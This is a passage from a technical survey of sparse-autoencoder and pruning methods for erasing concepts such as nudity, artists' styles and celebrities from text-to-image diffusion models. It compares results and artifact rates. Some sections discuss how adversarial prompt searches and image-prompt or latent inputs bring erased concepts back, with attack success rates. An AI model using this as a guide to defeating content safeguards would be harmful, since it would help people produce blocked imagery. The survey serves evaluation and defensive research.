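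Using one feature per concept shortens the search for settings. For each object, SAeUron tries seven multipliers with up to 30 different feature counts, for up to 210 combinations. SAEmnesia always suppresses one feature, so it tries only the seven multipliers, which cuts the search by 96.67%. But each training step takes about five times as long.

The accuracy gain is harder to judge, because it depends on which figures for SAeUron serve as the baseline:

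| Object erased | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, as rerun for the SAEmnesia paper | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |
| SAeUron, as published | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% | 89.96% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |

The 9.22% improvement claimed in the SAEmnesia abstract is the difference in points from the rerun. Against the published figures, the improvement is about 1.5 points, and both of SAEmnesia's retain accuracies are lower than SAeUron's. The published figures look like the better baseline, because when Kim and colleagues retrained SAeUron with its official code and original schedule, they got 77.35%, 95.68% and 95.20%, close to the results Cywiński and Deja reported. So SAEmnesia erases objects much more reliably than SAeUron, but it probably does more damage to everything else. On styles, the two methods are about equal.

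Cassano and colleagues also erased nine of the 20 objects one after another, keeping each earlier erasure in place. After the ninth, UA was 92.4% for SAEmnesia and 64% for SAeUron. The average of the two retain accuracies was 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron. About four in ten images of concepts meant to be kept were therefore unrecognisable, even with SAEmnesia.

Assigning each concept a single feature also doesn't guarantee that the feature represents only that concept. Cats and dogs overlap for ten denoising steps in both SAeUron and the main version of SAEmnesia. A version of SAEmnesia trained from scratch reduced the overlap to three steps, with an average score less than a point lower. Cassano and colleagues list as a limitation that the decorrelation term separates objects from styles but not from other objects.

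Suppressing one feature was not enough to remove nudity. It left 47 exposed body parts on I2P, compared with SAeUron's 18. Cassano and colleagues reduced the count to 9 by suppressing two features with a multiplier of −600. They suggest that nudity was too rare in the training data for a single feature to capture it. Labels also help little with concepts that the SAE never saw. When SAEmnesia was trained on half of the styles, its UA on the other half was 53.07%, barely above SAeUron's 50.69%.

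### Separating concepts without assigning features

Assigning one fixed feature to each concept is awkward when the target combines concepts, such as dogs in a cartoon style. Kim and colleagues let each concept use several features and train their SAE, SAEParate, to give each concept a distinct pattern of feature activity.

For each picture in a training batch, they average the feature strengths over the grid. The average gives more weight to positions that cross-attention links to the concept's name, so the sky behind the cat counts for little. They scale the result to length one and call it $u$. For two pictures $i$ and $j$ of the same concept, training then minimises

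$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_k / \tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all the other pictures in the batch and $\tau$ is 0.07. Suppose a batch holds two cats and a dog, and the two cats have a similarity of 0.9. If the first cat's similarity to the dog is 0.88, the loss is 0.56. If it is 0.6, the loss is 0.014. The small $\tau$ makes even slight confusions expensive.

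A single linear layer can't rearrange the activations enough to satisfy this loss, so SAEParate's encoder has an extra hidden layer. Kim and colleagues tested the loss and the extra layer separately and together on an eighth of the data. The plain SAE reached a UA of 58.14% on objects. The new loss alone raised it to 83.82%, the extra layer alone lowered it to 47.55%, and both together raised it to 95.59%.

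With the full data, SAEParate scores 95.20% (UA), 95.91% (IRA) and 94.26% (CRA) on objects. It erases objects as reliably as SAEmnesia and roughly matches SAeUron's published retain accuracies. No two objects share any of the features selected for suppression. The multiplier is between −0.1 and −1 for 18 of the 20 objects, whereas SAeUron's multipliers go down to −30.

The advantage is largest for combinations. SAEParate averages 94.52% over four scores, which also cover pictures that share only the object or only the style with the target. SalUn, the best of the earlier methods, averages 65.72%, SAeUron 56.93% and an adapted SAEmnesia 51.59%. But Kim and colleagues trained the SAE for this test with the 50 target combinations as labels and filled at least a fifth of every batch with them, so a developer who learned of a new combination after training might not get the same result.

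SAEParate also makes progress on the problem that ConceptPrune had with dog breeds. Kim and colleagues trained it to erase golden retrievers, with 13 other breeds grouped as "retain". Golden retrievers disappeared completely, and 77.2% of the other dogs were still recognisable. With SAeUron, golden retrievers remained in a quarter of the pictures, and only 33.1% of the other dogs were recognisable. After five objects were erased in succession, retain accuracy was 87.67% for SAEParate and 4.96% for SAeUron. SAEParate was less thorough in that test, though, and left butterflies recognisable in a third of the pictures.

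The guided sparse autoencoder (G-SAE), which Härle and colleagues developed for language models in 2025, also ties features to labelled concepts. Cassano and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models in *Look But Don't Touch*. Wherever the concept's feature is active enough, their version shifts the activation by a fixed amount along the concept's direction instead of replacing it. Its UA on objects is only 78.14%, but its retain accuracies are about 96%. Its erasure results are therefore similar to those published for SAeUron, but it detects objects considerably better.

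### What strong suppression does to a picture

A picture of an empty meadow and a picture of a grey blob count equally towards UA, because the classifier finds no horse in either. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues examined this difference by generating a picture of every object with and without erasure and recording the activations of the patches (grid positions) where the SAE detected the object. With the median multiplier, 27.6% of the values in SAeUron's edited activations and 28% in SAEmnesia's lay outside the original distribution.

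The lengths of the vectors changed even more. Unedited vectors had lengths around 100, while some edited ones reached 1,000. About half of the edited vectors had lengths outside the original distribution (51.3% for SAeUron and 44.7% for SAEmnesia). The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. A multiplier of −20 took a feature from 3 to −120, which moved the activation 123 units in one direction, more than the length of a typical unedited vector.

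The missing error term in Cassano and colleagues' version of SAeUron could explain part of the shift, but not all of it. G-SAE edits the original activation directly, without using a reconstruction, yet 99.5% of its edited vectors had abnormal lengths.

Cassano and colleagues measured visible damage by having a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, judge each picture. They told it to reject pictures with a large blob that breaks the surrounding style, pictures that are mostly one flat colour and pictures with a ghostly silhouette on an empty background. It found such artifacts in 2% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without erasure, compared with 57% with SAeUron, 49.8% with SAEmnesia and 43.1% with G-SAE.

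SAEmnesia's artifact rate is surprisingly high, given that its multipliers are on average less than a third as large as SAeUron's. This may be because the suppression rule scales each edit by the feature's average strength on the concept, which SAEmnesia's training increases. For the same reason, SAEParate's small multipliers might not prevent artifacts either. Kim and colleagues report FID but no artifact rate.

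On a subset of 150 pictures, the majority of 18 annotators found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures and in none of the unedited ones. Qwen detected artifacts in only 39.5% of SAEmnesia's pictures. Many of the pictures that count as successful erasures on UnlearnCanvas are therefore damaged. This may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to block a concept, but it undermines the claim that these methods remove one feature and leave the rest alone.

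The nudity results need the same caution because SAEmnesia with one suppressed feature had an artifact rate of 98% on those pictures. Its FID of 14.72 does not reflect these artifacts because it was measured on images generated from everyday captions, where the feature is rarely active.

### Replacing patches

Cassano and colleagues concluded that the features are good at finding a concept and bad at removing it. Their remedy, patch embedding replacement (PER), uses the SAE only as a detector. At each denoising step, it marks every patch where at least one of the concept's features exceeds its average strength. The mask $M$ is 1 at those patches and 0 elsewhere, and the next block receives

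$$\tilde x_{h,w} = (1 - M_{h,w})\,x_{h,w} + M_{h,w}\,x_{h',w'}$$

where $(h', w')$ is a patch drawn at random from the unmarked ones. If the SAE marks 40 of the 256 patches in a picture of a horse, each of the 40 receives a copy of the vector from one of the other 216, which might show grass or sky. There is no multiplier to tune. Each vector is one that the network has just computed for the same picture, so its values are ordinary, even if it now sits in an unusual place. If the SAE marks every patch, PER has nothing to copy and uses random noise.

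Marking only the detected patches is often not enough. With SAeUron's features, it gave a UA of just 49.12%. When PER also marked the adjacent patches, UA rose to 85.37%, but CRA fell from 97.95% to 86.55%. Cassano and colleagues explain that information about an object spreads into neighbouring patches, and later layers could presumably use it to rebuild the object. With SAEmnesia's features, replacing marked patches with the nearest unmarked patch instead of a random one lowered UA from 77.84% to 59.51%, probably because the nearest patches also contain traces of the object.

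How much padding PER needs depends on the detector. With G-SAE's features, UA was already 93.33% without any. Two patches of padding helped slightly with SAeUron but made the average worse with the other two SAEs, so Cassano and colleagues settled on one. These are the results for erased objects, before and after switching from suppression to PER:

| Features from | UA | IRA | CRA | Average | Artifacts |
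|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16% → 85.37% | 85.57% → 81.14% | 74.14% → 86.55% | 82.29% → 84.35% | 57.0% → 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% → 91.37% | 91.39% → 91.92% | 88.48% → 97.97% | 91.51% → 93.45% | 49.8% → 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 78.14% → 94.02% | 96.14% → 96.11% | 95.56% → 95.87% | 89.94% → 95.33% | 43.1% → 22.5% |

PER removes most of the artifacts but does not make SAeUron or SAEmnesia erase more. The gain is mostly in CRA, which here measures whether the style is still recognisable. This is expected, since the replacement patches come from the same picture and share its style. With G-SAE, PER raises UA by almost 16 points and gives the best average, 95.33%. This is close to SAEParate's 95.12% and SalUn's 94.28%, but PER requires neither retraining the generator nor searching for multipliers.

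In the 150-picture test, the annotators found artifacts in 10.0% of PER's pictures. In another test, 26 people compared pairs of pictures from SAEmnesia with and without PER. They preferred PER in 885 of 1,183 judgments and plain SAEmnesia in 42. The other 256 judgments were ties, including 231 in which people judged both pictures bad.

The detector limits how well PER works, and the benefits vary. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. For nudity, PER reduced SAEmnesia's count from 47 to 27 but left artifacts in 39.7% of the pictures. SAeUron's count rose from 18 to 21.

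The reliance on detection may also keep the erasure from being conditioning-independent. If a concept is introduced in a way that doesn't activate its features, PER marks no patches and leaves the image unchanged. Suppression has the same weakness because it also acts only where a feature exceeds its average.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses SAEs to check other erasure methods, a natural use because SAEs are better at detecting concepts than at editing them. It trains the SAEs on the original model's activations, keeps them fixed, and compares how strongly the concept's features respond before and after erasure.

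Features can also guide fine-tuning, so that nothing needs to be edited during generation. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects features that are strong and stay prominent across denoising steps when the prompt names the concept, and drops those that also score high when it doesn't. It then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that the selected features are suppressed while all the others respond as they did in the original model. The second constraint addresses Jiang and colleagues' criticism that SAeUron aims only to suppress the target's features and does not explicitly preserve the others.

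On I2P, PEAK reduced the number of exposed body parts from 582 to 6. The CLIP score on COCO captions barely changed, from 26.63 to 26.46, and FID was 41.59, the lowest of the ten erasure methods compared. STEREO, a fine-tuning method, also reached 6 body parts, but its FID was 54.24. Jiang and colleagues include no other SAE method in this comparison. Their count for the unedited model is 582, while the SAeUron and SAEmnesia papers report 743, so PEAK's 6 and SAEmnesia's 9 are not comparable. PEAK's features also come from a single block, so the constraint protects only what the SAE captures there.

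### Beyond Stable Diffusion 1.x

Nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and attempts on newer models have worked much less well. Cassano and colleagues tried PER on SDXL Turbo, a larger model that can generate a picture in a single step, using an SAE that Surkov and colleagues had trained for it. Ordinary suppression produced artifacts in 61% of pictures and reached a UA of only 13.92%. PER cut the artifacts to 8%, but its UA was 14.41%, so the object remained in about six of every seven pictures.

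PER repaired the pictures without erasing the object. A combined score that includes artifacts rose from 46.15% to 64.16%, but the average of UA and IRA was 50.24%, and a method that did nothing would score 50% (0% UA and 100% IRA). PER likely failed to erase objects because this SAE doesn't detect them well enough, or because SDXL Turbo also generates them in other blocks. Surkov and colleagues had also found it hard to delete objects with their SAE.

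Training the sparse autoencoder with concept labels helps erase the target concept, but the model becomes worse at generating other concepts in the same domain. When Cassano and colleagues trained SAEmnesia, which uses such labels, for SDXL Turbo, unlearning accuracy (UA) was 63.63%, but in-domain retain accuracy (IRA) fell to 45.15%. The classifiers used to score the images may have caused some of the errors, because they were trained on images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

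Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, passes image vectors and text vectors through the same blocks and updates both. Kim and colleagues point out that if an edit removes a concept from the image vectors, the text vectors can bring it back in the next block. The model also has no separate cross-attention layer from which SAEParate could take its weights. In a preliminary trial with a simplified SAEParate, they placed the SAE in the image stream at the eighth of 24 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo. SAEParate scored 71.7% on UA and 60.3% on retain accuracy, an average of 66.0%, while SAeUron scored 43.3% and 70.8%, an average of 57.1%. SAEParate's features separated the concepts slightly better than SAeUron's, but far less cleanly than in the U-Net. The SAEmnesia paper leaves transformers such as FLUX to future work.

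The most thorough redesign is for video. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply an SAE to text-to-video diffusion transformers, which they say nobody had done before. An ordinary SAE processes each position separately, ignoring its neighbours. EraseSAE uses convolutions, so each feature depends on a small neighbourhood of the frame. It also penalises sudden changes between consecutive frames, which reduces flicker.

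Its SAE has two branches. The context branch learns to rebuild the background, and the concept branch learns to rebuild the region containing the target, using a separate group of features for each concept. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two regions during training with the model's cross-attention maps, which show where each word affects the image. The loss penalises the context branch for any output inside the target region, so the concept branch has to rebuild that region.

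EraseSAE chooses which features to suppress by comparing activations from paired prompts with and without the concept. At every denoising step, it uses these features to compute a new mask and suppresses them only inside it. As in PER, the features locate the concept, but EraseSAE also modifies them and adjusts classifier-free guidance within the mask.

Wang and colleagues report that EraseSAE beats the strongest competing method by 34.5% in erasure accuracy and 8.3% in structural similarity, a measure of how closely the edited video matches the original. Since each target has its own group of features, the developer must list the concepts before training. The prompts and cross-attention maps also define those concepts through words, so strong results on text prompts don't show whether the same features would respond to a concept that came from a picture.

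## Removing features in the text encoder instead

A developer can also put the SAE in the text encoder, so that the edit happens before the image network runs. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder has 12 transformer blocks and takes prompts of up to 77 tokens. Three methods from 2025 train an SAE on the output of one of these blocks and edit that output once per prompt, leaving the U-Net unchanged.

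In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for working in the text encoder instead of the U-Net. The U-Net runs about 50 times per picture, so even a small change to it can have unexpected effects. Many U-Net methods also edit only the key and value matrices, which process text anyway. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the text encoder without an SAE. They cite earlier work which found that attributes are located in a few components of the text encoder but spread widely over the U-Net.

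### Interpret-then-Deactivate

Tian and colleagues call their method Interpret-then-Deactivate (ItD). Its SAE works on the output of the eighth block and has 524,288 features, of which 64 are active for each token. To erase people and artistic styles, they trained it on 57,000 texts: 200 celebrity names in 100 sentence templates each, 200 artists' names in 35 templates each, and 30,000 COCO captions. Training took 56 minutes on one graphics card. To erase nudity, they trained another SAE on the COCO captions and 10,000 user prompts with high scores for unsafe content.

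To find a person's features, ItD encodes the name. "Bill Clinton" has two tokens, so each feature has two strengths, and ItD keeps the larger. The features with the highest values form the set $F_C$. ItD then removes every feature that also belongs to a concept worth keeping:

$$\hat F_C = F_C \setminus \bigcup_{r \in \text{retain}} F_r$$

If Clinton's set is {3, 8, 15, 40} and other people's names activate 3 and 15, only 8 and 40 remain. For celebrities, the retain list holds 100 other celebrities and 1,000 COCO captions. To erase several concepts, ItD combines their sets.

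During generation, ItD multiplies the strengths of the selected features by zero or a negative factor, and the SAE rebuilds the embedding from the result. Unlike SAeUron, ItD doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so every prompt would lose whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. To avoid this, ItD also uses the SAE to detect the target, by comparing the original embedding $e$ with the edited reconstruction $\hat e$. If $\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$ is below a threshold, the prompt presumably doesn't contain the target, and ItD uses the original embedding unchanged.

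Suppose the SAE's ordinary squared error is 5 and a selected feature has strength 3. Setting the feature to zero raises the squared error to roughly 14. Multiplying it by −2 changes its strength from 3 to −6, which raises the squared error to roughly 86 and makes the target much easier to detect. This is consistent with the experiments, where the detector worked well with factors below −1. Tian and colleagues call the detector a zero-shot classifier because it needs no training on labelled prompts.

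The researchers erased 50 celebrities at once and checked the images with a face-recognition program. The strongest competing methods, MACE and CPE, add small trained modules to the cross-attention layers.

| | Erased celebrities recognised | 100 other celebrities recognised | FID on user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | over 99% | 89.12% | – |
| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 9.46 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 11.10 |
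| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 4.18 |
| ItD | 0.00% | 89.12% | 0.91 |

The FID column appears to measure distance from the unedited model's images on 10,000 prompts from real users. When the detector doesn't flag a prompt, the model generates the same image as before, so ItD matches the unedited model exactly on the other celebrities. The retention figures therefore mostly measure how rarely the detector flags a prompt by mistake. The 100 other celebrities are an easy test because the SAE was trained on their names and ItD avoids removing their features. The user prompts are a better test because this SAE was not trained on them, and the low FID suggests the detector makes few mistakes there too.

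SAeUron, by contrast, could hardly erase humans, but it had to remove human figures altogether, while ItD had to remove only particular faces. A name is also easier to target in text than a face is in the image network, because a name is one or two tokens that rarely mean anything else.

The same SAE also erased 100 artists' styles. The CLIP score for prompts naming these artists fell from 29.72 to 19.88, while the score for 100 other artists stayed at 29.02. The evaluation didn't use a style classifier, so it is unclear how many pictures still showed an erased style.

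For nudity, ItD reduced the number of exposed body parts on I2P from 743 to 18, while CPE reduced it to 40. ItD did not reduce male genitalia, which accounted for ten of the 18 but only seven of the original 743. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.02 to 30.42. Tian and colleagues also claim that ItD is robust to UnlearnDiff, a tool that searches for adversarial prompts. Its attack success rate was 12.61% against ItD and 76.05% against ESD.

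### Changing one feature

In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) argue that changing one SAE feature (the "neuron" of the title) is enough to erase a concept. Their method, Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure (SNCE), uses a much smaller SAE, with 3,072 features, on the output of the ninth block. They trained the SAE on 30,000 texts, made up of the I2P prompts and user prompts with high scores for unsafe content.

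For each concept, a language model wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they mention the concept. SNCE rejects any feature that is active in the prompts without the concept, which is stricter than ConceptPrune's requirement that a neuron be merely more active with it. It ranks the remaining features by

$$s_i = f_i \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the normalised strength of feature $i$ at token position $j$, and $f_i$ is the number of positions where the feature is active. The sum also grows with that number, so frequency counts twice. With 1,000 positions, a feature that is active at 90 of them with strength 0.5 scores 4.05. One that is active at 30 with strength 0.9 scores only 0.81.

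To erase nudity, SNCE encodes a list of words for it and measures the strength of the chosen feature in that encoding. It then multiplies the strength by 0.8 and subtracts that much of the feature's direction from the prompt's embedding. Because the strength comes from the word list rather than the prompt, the formula as written applies the same shift to every prompt, including unrelated ones such as a request for a bowl of fruit.

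Removing one feature reduced the number of exposed body parts on I2P from 646 to 25. Removing 20 reduced it to 17, the figure that later papers tend to cite. These results are not directly comparable with ItD's 18, because the unedited model's count in the ItD paper was 743. With one feature removed, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.34 to 30.97, and FID relative to the unedited model's pictures was 15.85. This FID would be close to zero if the edit left harmless pictures alone, so the edit clearly changes them.

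SNCE was less effective against violence. It reduced the share of violent pictures from 40.1% to 17.7%, slightly worse than ESD, which reduced it to 16.7%. The SNCE paper shows only example pictures for guns and knives, and it doesn't include tests on identities or artistic styles.

*OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the damage to harmless pictures. It sets the sensitive features to zero, finds the harmless features whose strengths change most as a result, and removes from the edit any component along those features' directions. This left five exposed body parts on I2P and an FID of 1.15. The paper credits the removal of those components, but the edit also depends on how active the sensitive features are in the prompt, so it almost vanishes for a harmless caption. That alone could explain much of the improvement in FID. The paper's comparison with "direct" suppression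 doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the figures it gives for direct suppression are identical to SNCE's published ones with 20 features.

The choice of encoder layer also matters. OrthoEraser left 5 detections when it edited layer 10, 17 when it edited layer 9 and 24 when it edited layer 3.

### Shifting along the whole concept

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, don't select features at all. They trained an SAE of the same size as SNCE's on the I2P prompts, using the output of the tenth block. To change a concept, they encode a short description of it, $x_C$, and add the decoded result to the prompt's embedding $x$:

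$$x' = x + \lambda\,W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x_C)$$

A negative $\lambda$ removes the concept and a positive one adds it. They used −0.5 for I2P and −0.7 for adversarial prompts. As in SNCE, the shift is the same for every prompt. Apart from the SAE's constant offset and reconstruction error, this is the same as subtracting part of the description's embedding. In their example images, subtracting the embedding directly removed nudity less completely or made the image worse.

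The share of I2P pictures with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, compared with 1.50% for SNCE. On COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8 and FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67. When 22 people compared harmless pictures with and without the edit, they preferred each about equally often. Violence was much harder to remove, and 43.73% of pictures generated from 750 adversarial prompts were still violent. For photographic styles, Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a separate SAE on about 4,000 prompts covering 40 styles. This SAE can make a picture more or less minimalist, for example, but they report no erasure score for styles.

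SNCE and Concept Steerers both trained their SAEs on the I2P prompts and then tested on them, so prompt sets that the SAEs had not seen are a fairer test. On P4D, a set of 151 adversarial prompts, nudity appeared in 98.7% of the unedited model's pictures, 42.6% of SNCE's and 1.99% of Concept Steerers'. SNCE probably did worse because it leaves most of the concept's features in place, where adversarial text can still activate them. On another set, Ring-A-Bell, the two methods were about equal, at 6.32% and 7.02%.

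Kim and Ghadiyaram claim the best average robustness across four adversarial sets, at 4.28%, but their own table lists a lower 1.68% for MACE. MACE also has a lower CLIP score, at 28.7. The P4D prompts came from attacks on other erasure methods, so they don't measure how well a tester could do by attacking these SAEs directly.

### Inputs that bypass the text encoder

Farashah and colleagues describe a text-to-image model as a text encoder $\tau$ followed by a generator $G$. Adding the other inputs to their notation, the picture is

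$$G(\tau(p),\, x_T,\, v)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $x_T$ the starting latent and $v$ an image prompt, if there is one. Erasure in the text encoder replaces $\tau$ with an edited version and leaves $G$ alone. Suppose someone enters a neutral prompt that the edit doesn't change and requests the concept through $x_T$ or $v$. All the inputs to $G$ are then the same as in the original model, so the picture is the same too. This follows from the design, whatever features the method selects and however well it performs on text.

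ItD leaves a neutral prompt unchanged when its detector lets the prompt through, so the argument holds exactly in that case. SNCE and Concept Steerers shift neutral prompts too, which might weaken a concept that arrives through an image prompt, but the generator can still draw it. Learned embeddings are a borderline case because they pass through the edited block if they replace a word at the encoder's input, but not if they replace the encoder's output.

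Tian and colleagues argue that erasing a concept from the text embedding is enough to keep it out of the picture, because the embedding mostly determines what the picture shows. That is reasonable when generation starts from random noise. But the U-Net in their formula for a denoising step also receives the noisy latent, which can carry the concept if the latent comes from an existing picture.

A proof by Farashah and colleagues depends on the same condition. They show that

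$$R_c \le R_{\neg c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $R_c$ is the probability that the edited model draws the concept when a prompt requests it, $R_{\neg c}$ is the probability for harmless prompts, and $d$ measures how well a classifier can tell the two groups of embeddings apart. If the edit makes them indistinguishable, $d$ is zero and requesting the concept no longer makes it more likely. The proof assumes that the sampling noise is independent of the prompt. A starting latent computed from a picture of the concept breaks this assumption, so the bound no longer applies.

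The papers on ItD, SNCE and Concept Steerers report no tests with image prompts or inverted latents, though Kim and Ghadiyaram acknowledge that their method uses only the text encoder and ignores the information in the model's visual embeddings. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* argues that a concept's absence from the outputs does not prove it has been removed from the model, and cites an earlier audit in which erased concepts returned through visual context. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, object that the add-on module in Concept Steerers can be removed, which is also Kumar and colleagues' objection to SAeUron.

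### Cost and reuse

Text-encoder methods add little to generation time. ItD's SAE accounts for 0.22% of generation time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, however many concepts it erases. Concept Steerers adds 0.14 seconds to a generation time of 3.02 seconds. An SAE in the U-Net has to run at every step, and how much it slows generation depends on the model. SAeUron added about 2% in its original evaluation, but Xiahou and colleagues measured 73.3% on SDXL Turbo, which needs just one step.

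Adding another concept to erase is even easier than with SAeUron, because the developer can find its features from text without generating any pictures. However, the training texts for ItD's SAE included the names that Tian and colleagues erased, so their results don't show how well the method works for names missing from those texts.

Many image generators share a few text encoders, so one SAE could in principle work in several of them. Kim and Ghadiyaram give this as a reason for their design, though they trained new SAEs for SDXL Turbo and FLUX, whose encoders differ at least partly from Stable Diffusion 1.4's. A method without an SAE provides better evidence for reuse. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) fine-tunes early layers of the text encoder and reports that the edited encoder also works in FLUX and in customised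 versions of Stable Diffusion. It also reports better results from combining the edited encoder with erasure in the denoising network. This combination would give the model some protection against inputs that bypass the text encoder.

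## Robustness to adversarial text

If a concept is gone from the image network, no wording of the prompt should make the network generate it. Adversarial text tests this because it is optimised to bring an erased concept back.

### What the tests assume and measure

UnlearnDiffAtk is a white-box test in which the tester uses the erased model itself to search for prompts that make that particular model generate the erased concept. The result is an attack success rate, so a lower rate means the erasure is more robust.

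Ring-A-Bell and MMA are black-box tests here, meaning that the testers prepare the prompts without using the erased model. They run the same prompts on every method. The MMA set has 1,000 prompts written to get past the text and image filters of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Chavhan and colleagues use both sets to test nudity erasure and measure how far the number of nude pictures falls compared with the unedited model, so a higher score is better.

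Each of the three tests uses a style classifier, an object classifier or a nudity detector to check whether the concept is back. Some of these programs report the concept on much weaker evidence than others, which affects several of the results below.

### Why fine-tuned models give way

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside models that ESD had edited. They had already identified "concept neurons", the channels whose activity drops most when ESD erases a concept. They then measured how strongly each channel of the edited model reacts when adversarial text replaces an ordinary prompt:

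$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde z(c) - \tilde z(c_{\text{adv}}) \rVert_1$$

Here $\tilde z(c)$ is the channel's map of values for a prompt that names the concept, and $\tilde z(c_{\text{adv}})$ is the map for the adversarial version. The experiment used 104 pairs of prompts for nudity, 42 for Van Gogh's style and 39 for churches. For all three, concept neurons changed more than other neurons throughout denoising. Heat maps of individual channels all show the channel active in the original model, quiet after ESD and active again under adversarial text.

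The heat maps matter because $\delta$ measures the size of a change but not its direction. $\delta$ also doesn't correct for how active a channel normally is, so a channel with large values may have a large $\delta$ whenever the prompt changes. A comparison with harmless rewordings would have strengthened the case, but the diagnosis is consistent with how fine-tuning works.

Suppose a neuron receives a signal of 2 whenever the latent starts to look like a church. Fine-tuning can silence the neuron by adding a signal of −2 that depends on the word "church". For ordinary prompts, the two signals cancel and the neuron appears inactive. Text that evokes a church without triggering the second signal leaves the neuron at 2. Zeroing the weight that carries the first signal, as pruning can do, would remove that connection's contribution for every prompt, so the model could generate a church only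 through other weights.

### How much learned masks help

Yang and colleagues tested their learned masks, P-ESD (trained with ESD's loss) and P-AC (with that of Ablating Concepts), under UnlearnDiffAtk and under P4D, which they ran as a new search against each model. The table shows the share of pictures without nudity:

| | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 60% | 14% | 13% |
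| Ablating Concepts | 63% | 17% | 26% |
| P-AC | 83% | 36% | 42% |
| ESD | 80% | 40% | 39% |
| P-ESD | 95% | 86% | 82% |

The abstract reports a gain from pruning of nearly 40% for explicit content and 30% for artistic style. For nudity, the gain is 46 and 43 percentage points with ESD's loss, but only 19 and 16 with the loss from Ablating Concepts. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, P-AC does slightly worse than unpruned ESD. Pruning helps with both losses, but the loss used to select the weights matters at least as much.

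For Van Gogh's style, P-ESD kept 90% of pictures free of the style under UnlearnDiffAtk and 86% under P4D. A picture counted as a failure if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions, which is a strict criterion. But P-ESD erases styles by pruning cross-attention, so this result is evidence about pruning the text mapping.

The results for objects are much less clear. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, an average of 80.5% of P-ESD's pictures were free of the target object across tench, parachutes, churches and garbage trucks, compared with 72.5% for ESD and 84.5% for UCE. P-ESD did worse than ESD on garbage trucks, and under P4D it did worse on parachutes. UCE resisted the attacks as well as pruning did even though it edits only the text mapping, so a good score under adversarial text is weak evidence that a method has removed anything deeper in the network.

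Another experiment by Yang and colleagues raises doubts about what the masks remove. They zeroed the smallest 10% of all weights, either before or after an ordinary ESD edit. This also made the erasure more robust, even though the weights were chosen without regard to nudity. P-ESD did better while removing far fewer weights, so choosing them with the erasure loss clearly helps. But some of the robustness may come from having a sparser network, which reacts less to small changes in its input.

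### ConceptPrune under attack

Chavhan and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on ConceptPrune, with these attack success rates:

| | ESD | UCE | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, classifier's best guess | 32% | 94% | 2% |
| Van Gogh, among its best three | 76% | 100% | 24% |
| Parachute | 54% | 43% | 34% |
| Tench | 36% | 22% | 10.4% |
| Garbage truck | 24% | 38% | 0% |
| Church | 60% | 68% | 22.2% |
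| Nudity | 76.1% | 93.2% | 64.8% |

ConceptPrune has the lowest rate in every row. Its 2% for Van Gogh appears to understate how often traces of his style return, because the style was among the classifier's top three guesses in 24% of cases. ConceptPrune still does far better than UCE, and the weights it removes lie outside the text mapping.

The exception is nudity, for which the search succeeded against ConceptPrune in almost two thirds of cases. A developer who had run only the black-box tests, which use fixed prompts, would have thought the problem nearly solved. In those tests, ConceptPrune produced 85.2% fewer nude pictures than the unedited model on Ring-A-Bell and 95.6% fewer on MMA. The reductions were 52.8% and 87.3% for ESD, and 67.6% and 63.3% for UCE.

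### Why nudity differs

Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. A garbage truck counts as recovered only if a classifier ranks that label above every other ImageNet class, whereas nudity counts if a detector finds the right kind of exposed skin anywhere in the picture. Even Stable Diffusion 2, which saw little explicit material because its training data was filtered, had an attack success rate of 73.8% in this test. A high rate therefore doesn't show that an erasure method left the concept intact.

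The rate under attack may also include prompts that would have succeeded without an attack. Yang and colleagues used the I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity, and ESD failed on 20% of them with their original wording. In Tae and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune failed on nearly a quarter of a similar selection. Chavhan and colleagues give only the rate under attack in their comparison, so it is unclear how many of the failures the adversarial text caused.

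These explanations are incomplete. Under the same kind of attack, P-ESD, which is also a pruned model, generated nudity in only 14% of cases and churches in 36%, so nudity is not especially hard for pruning in general.

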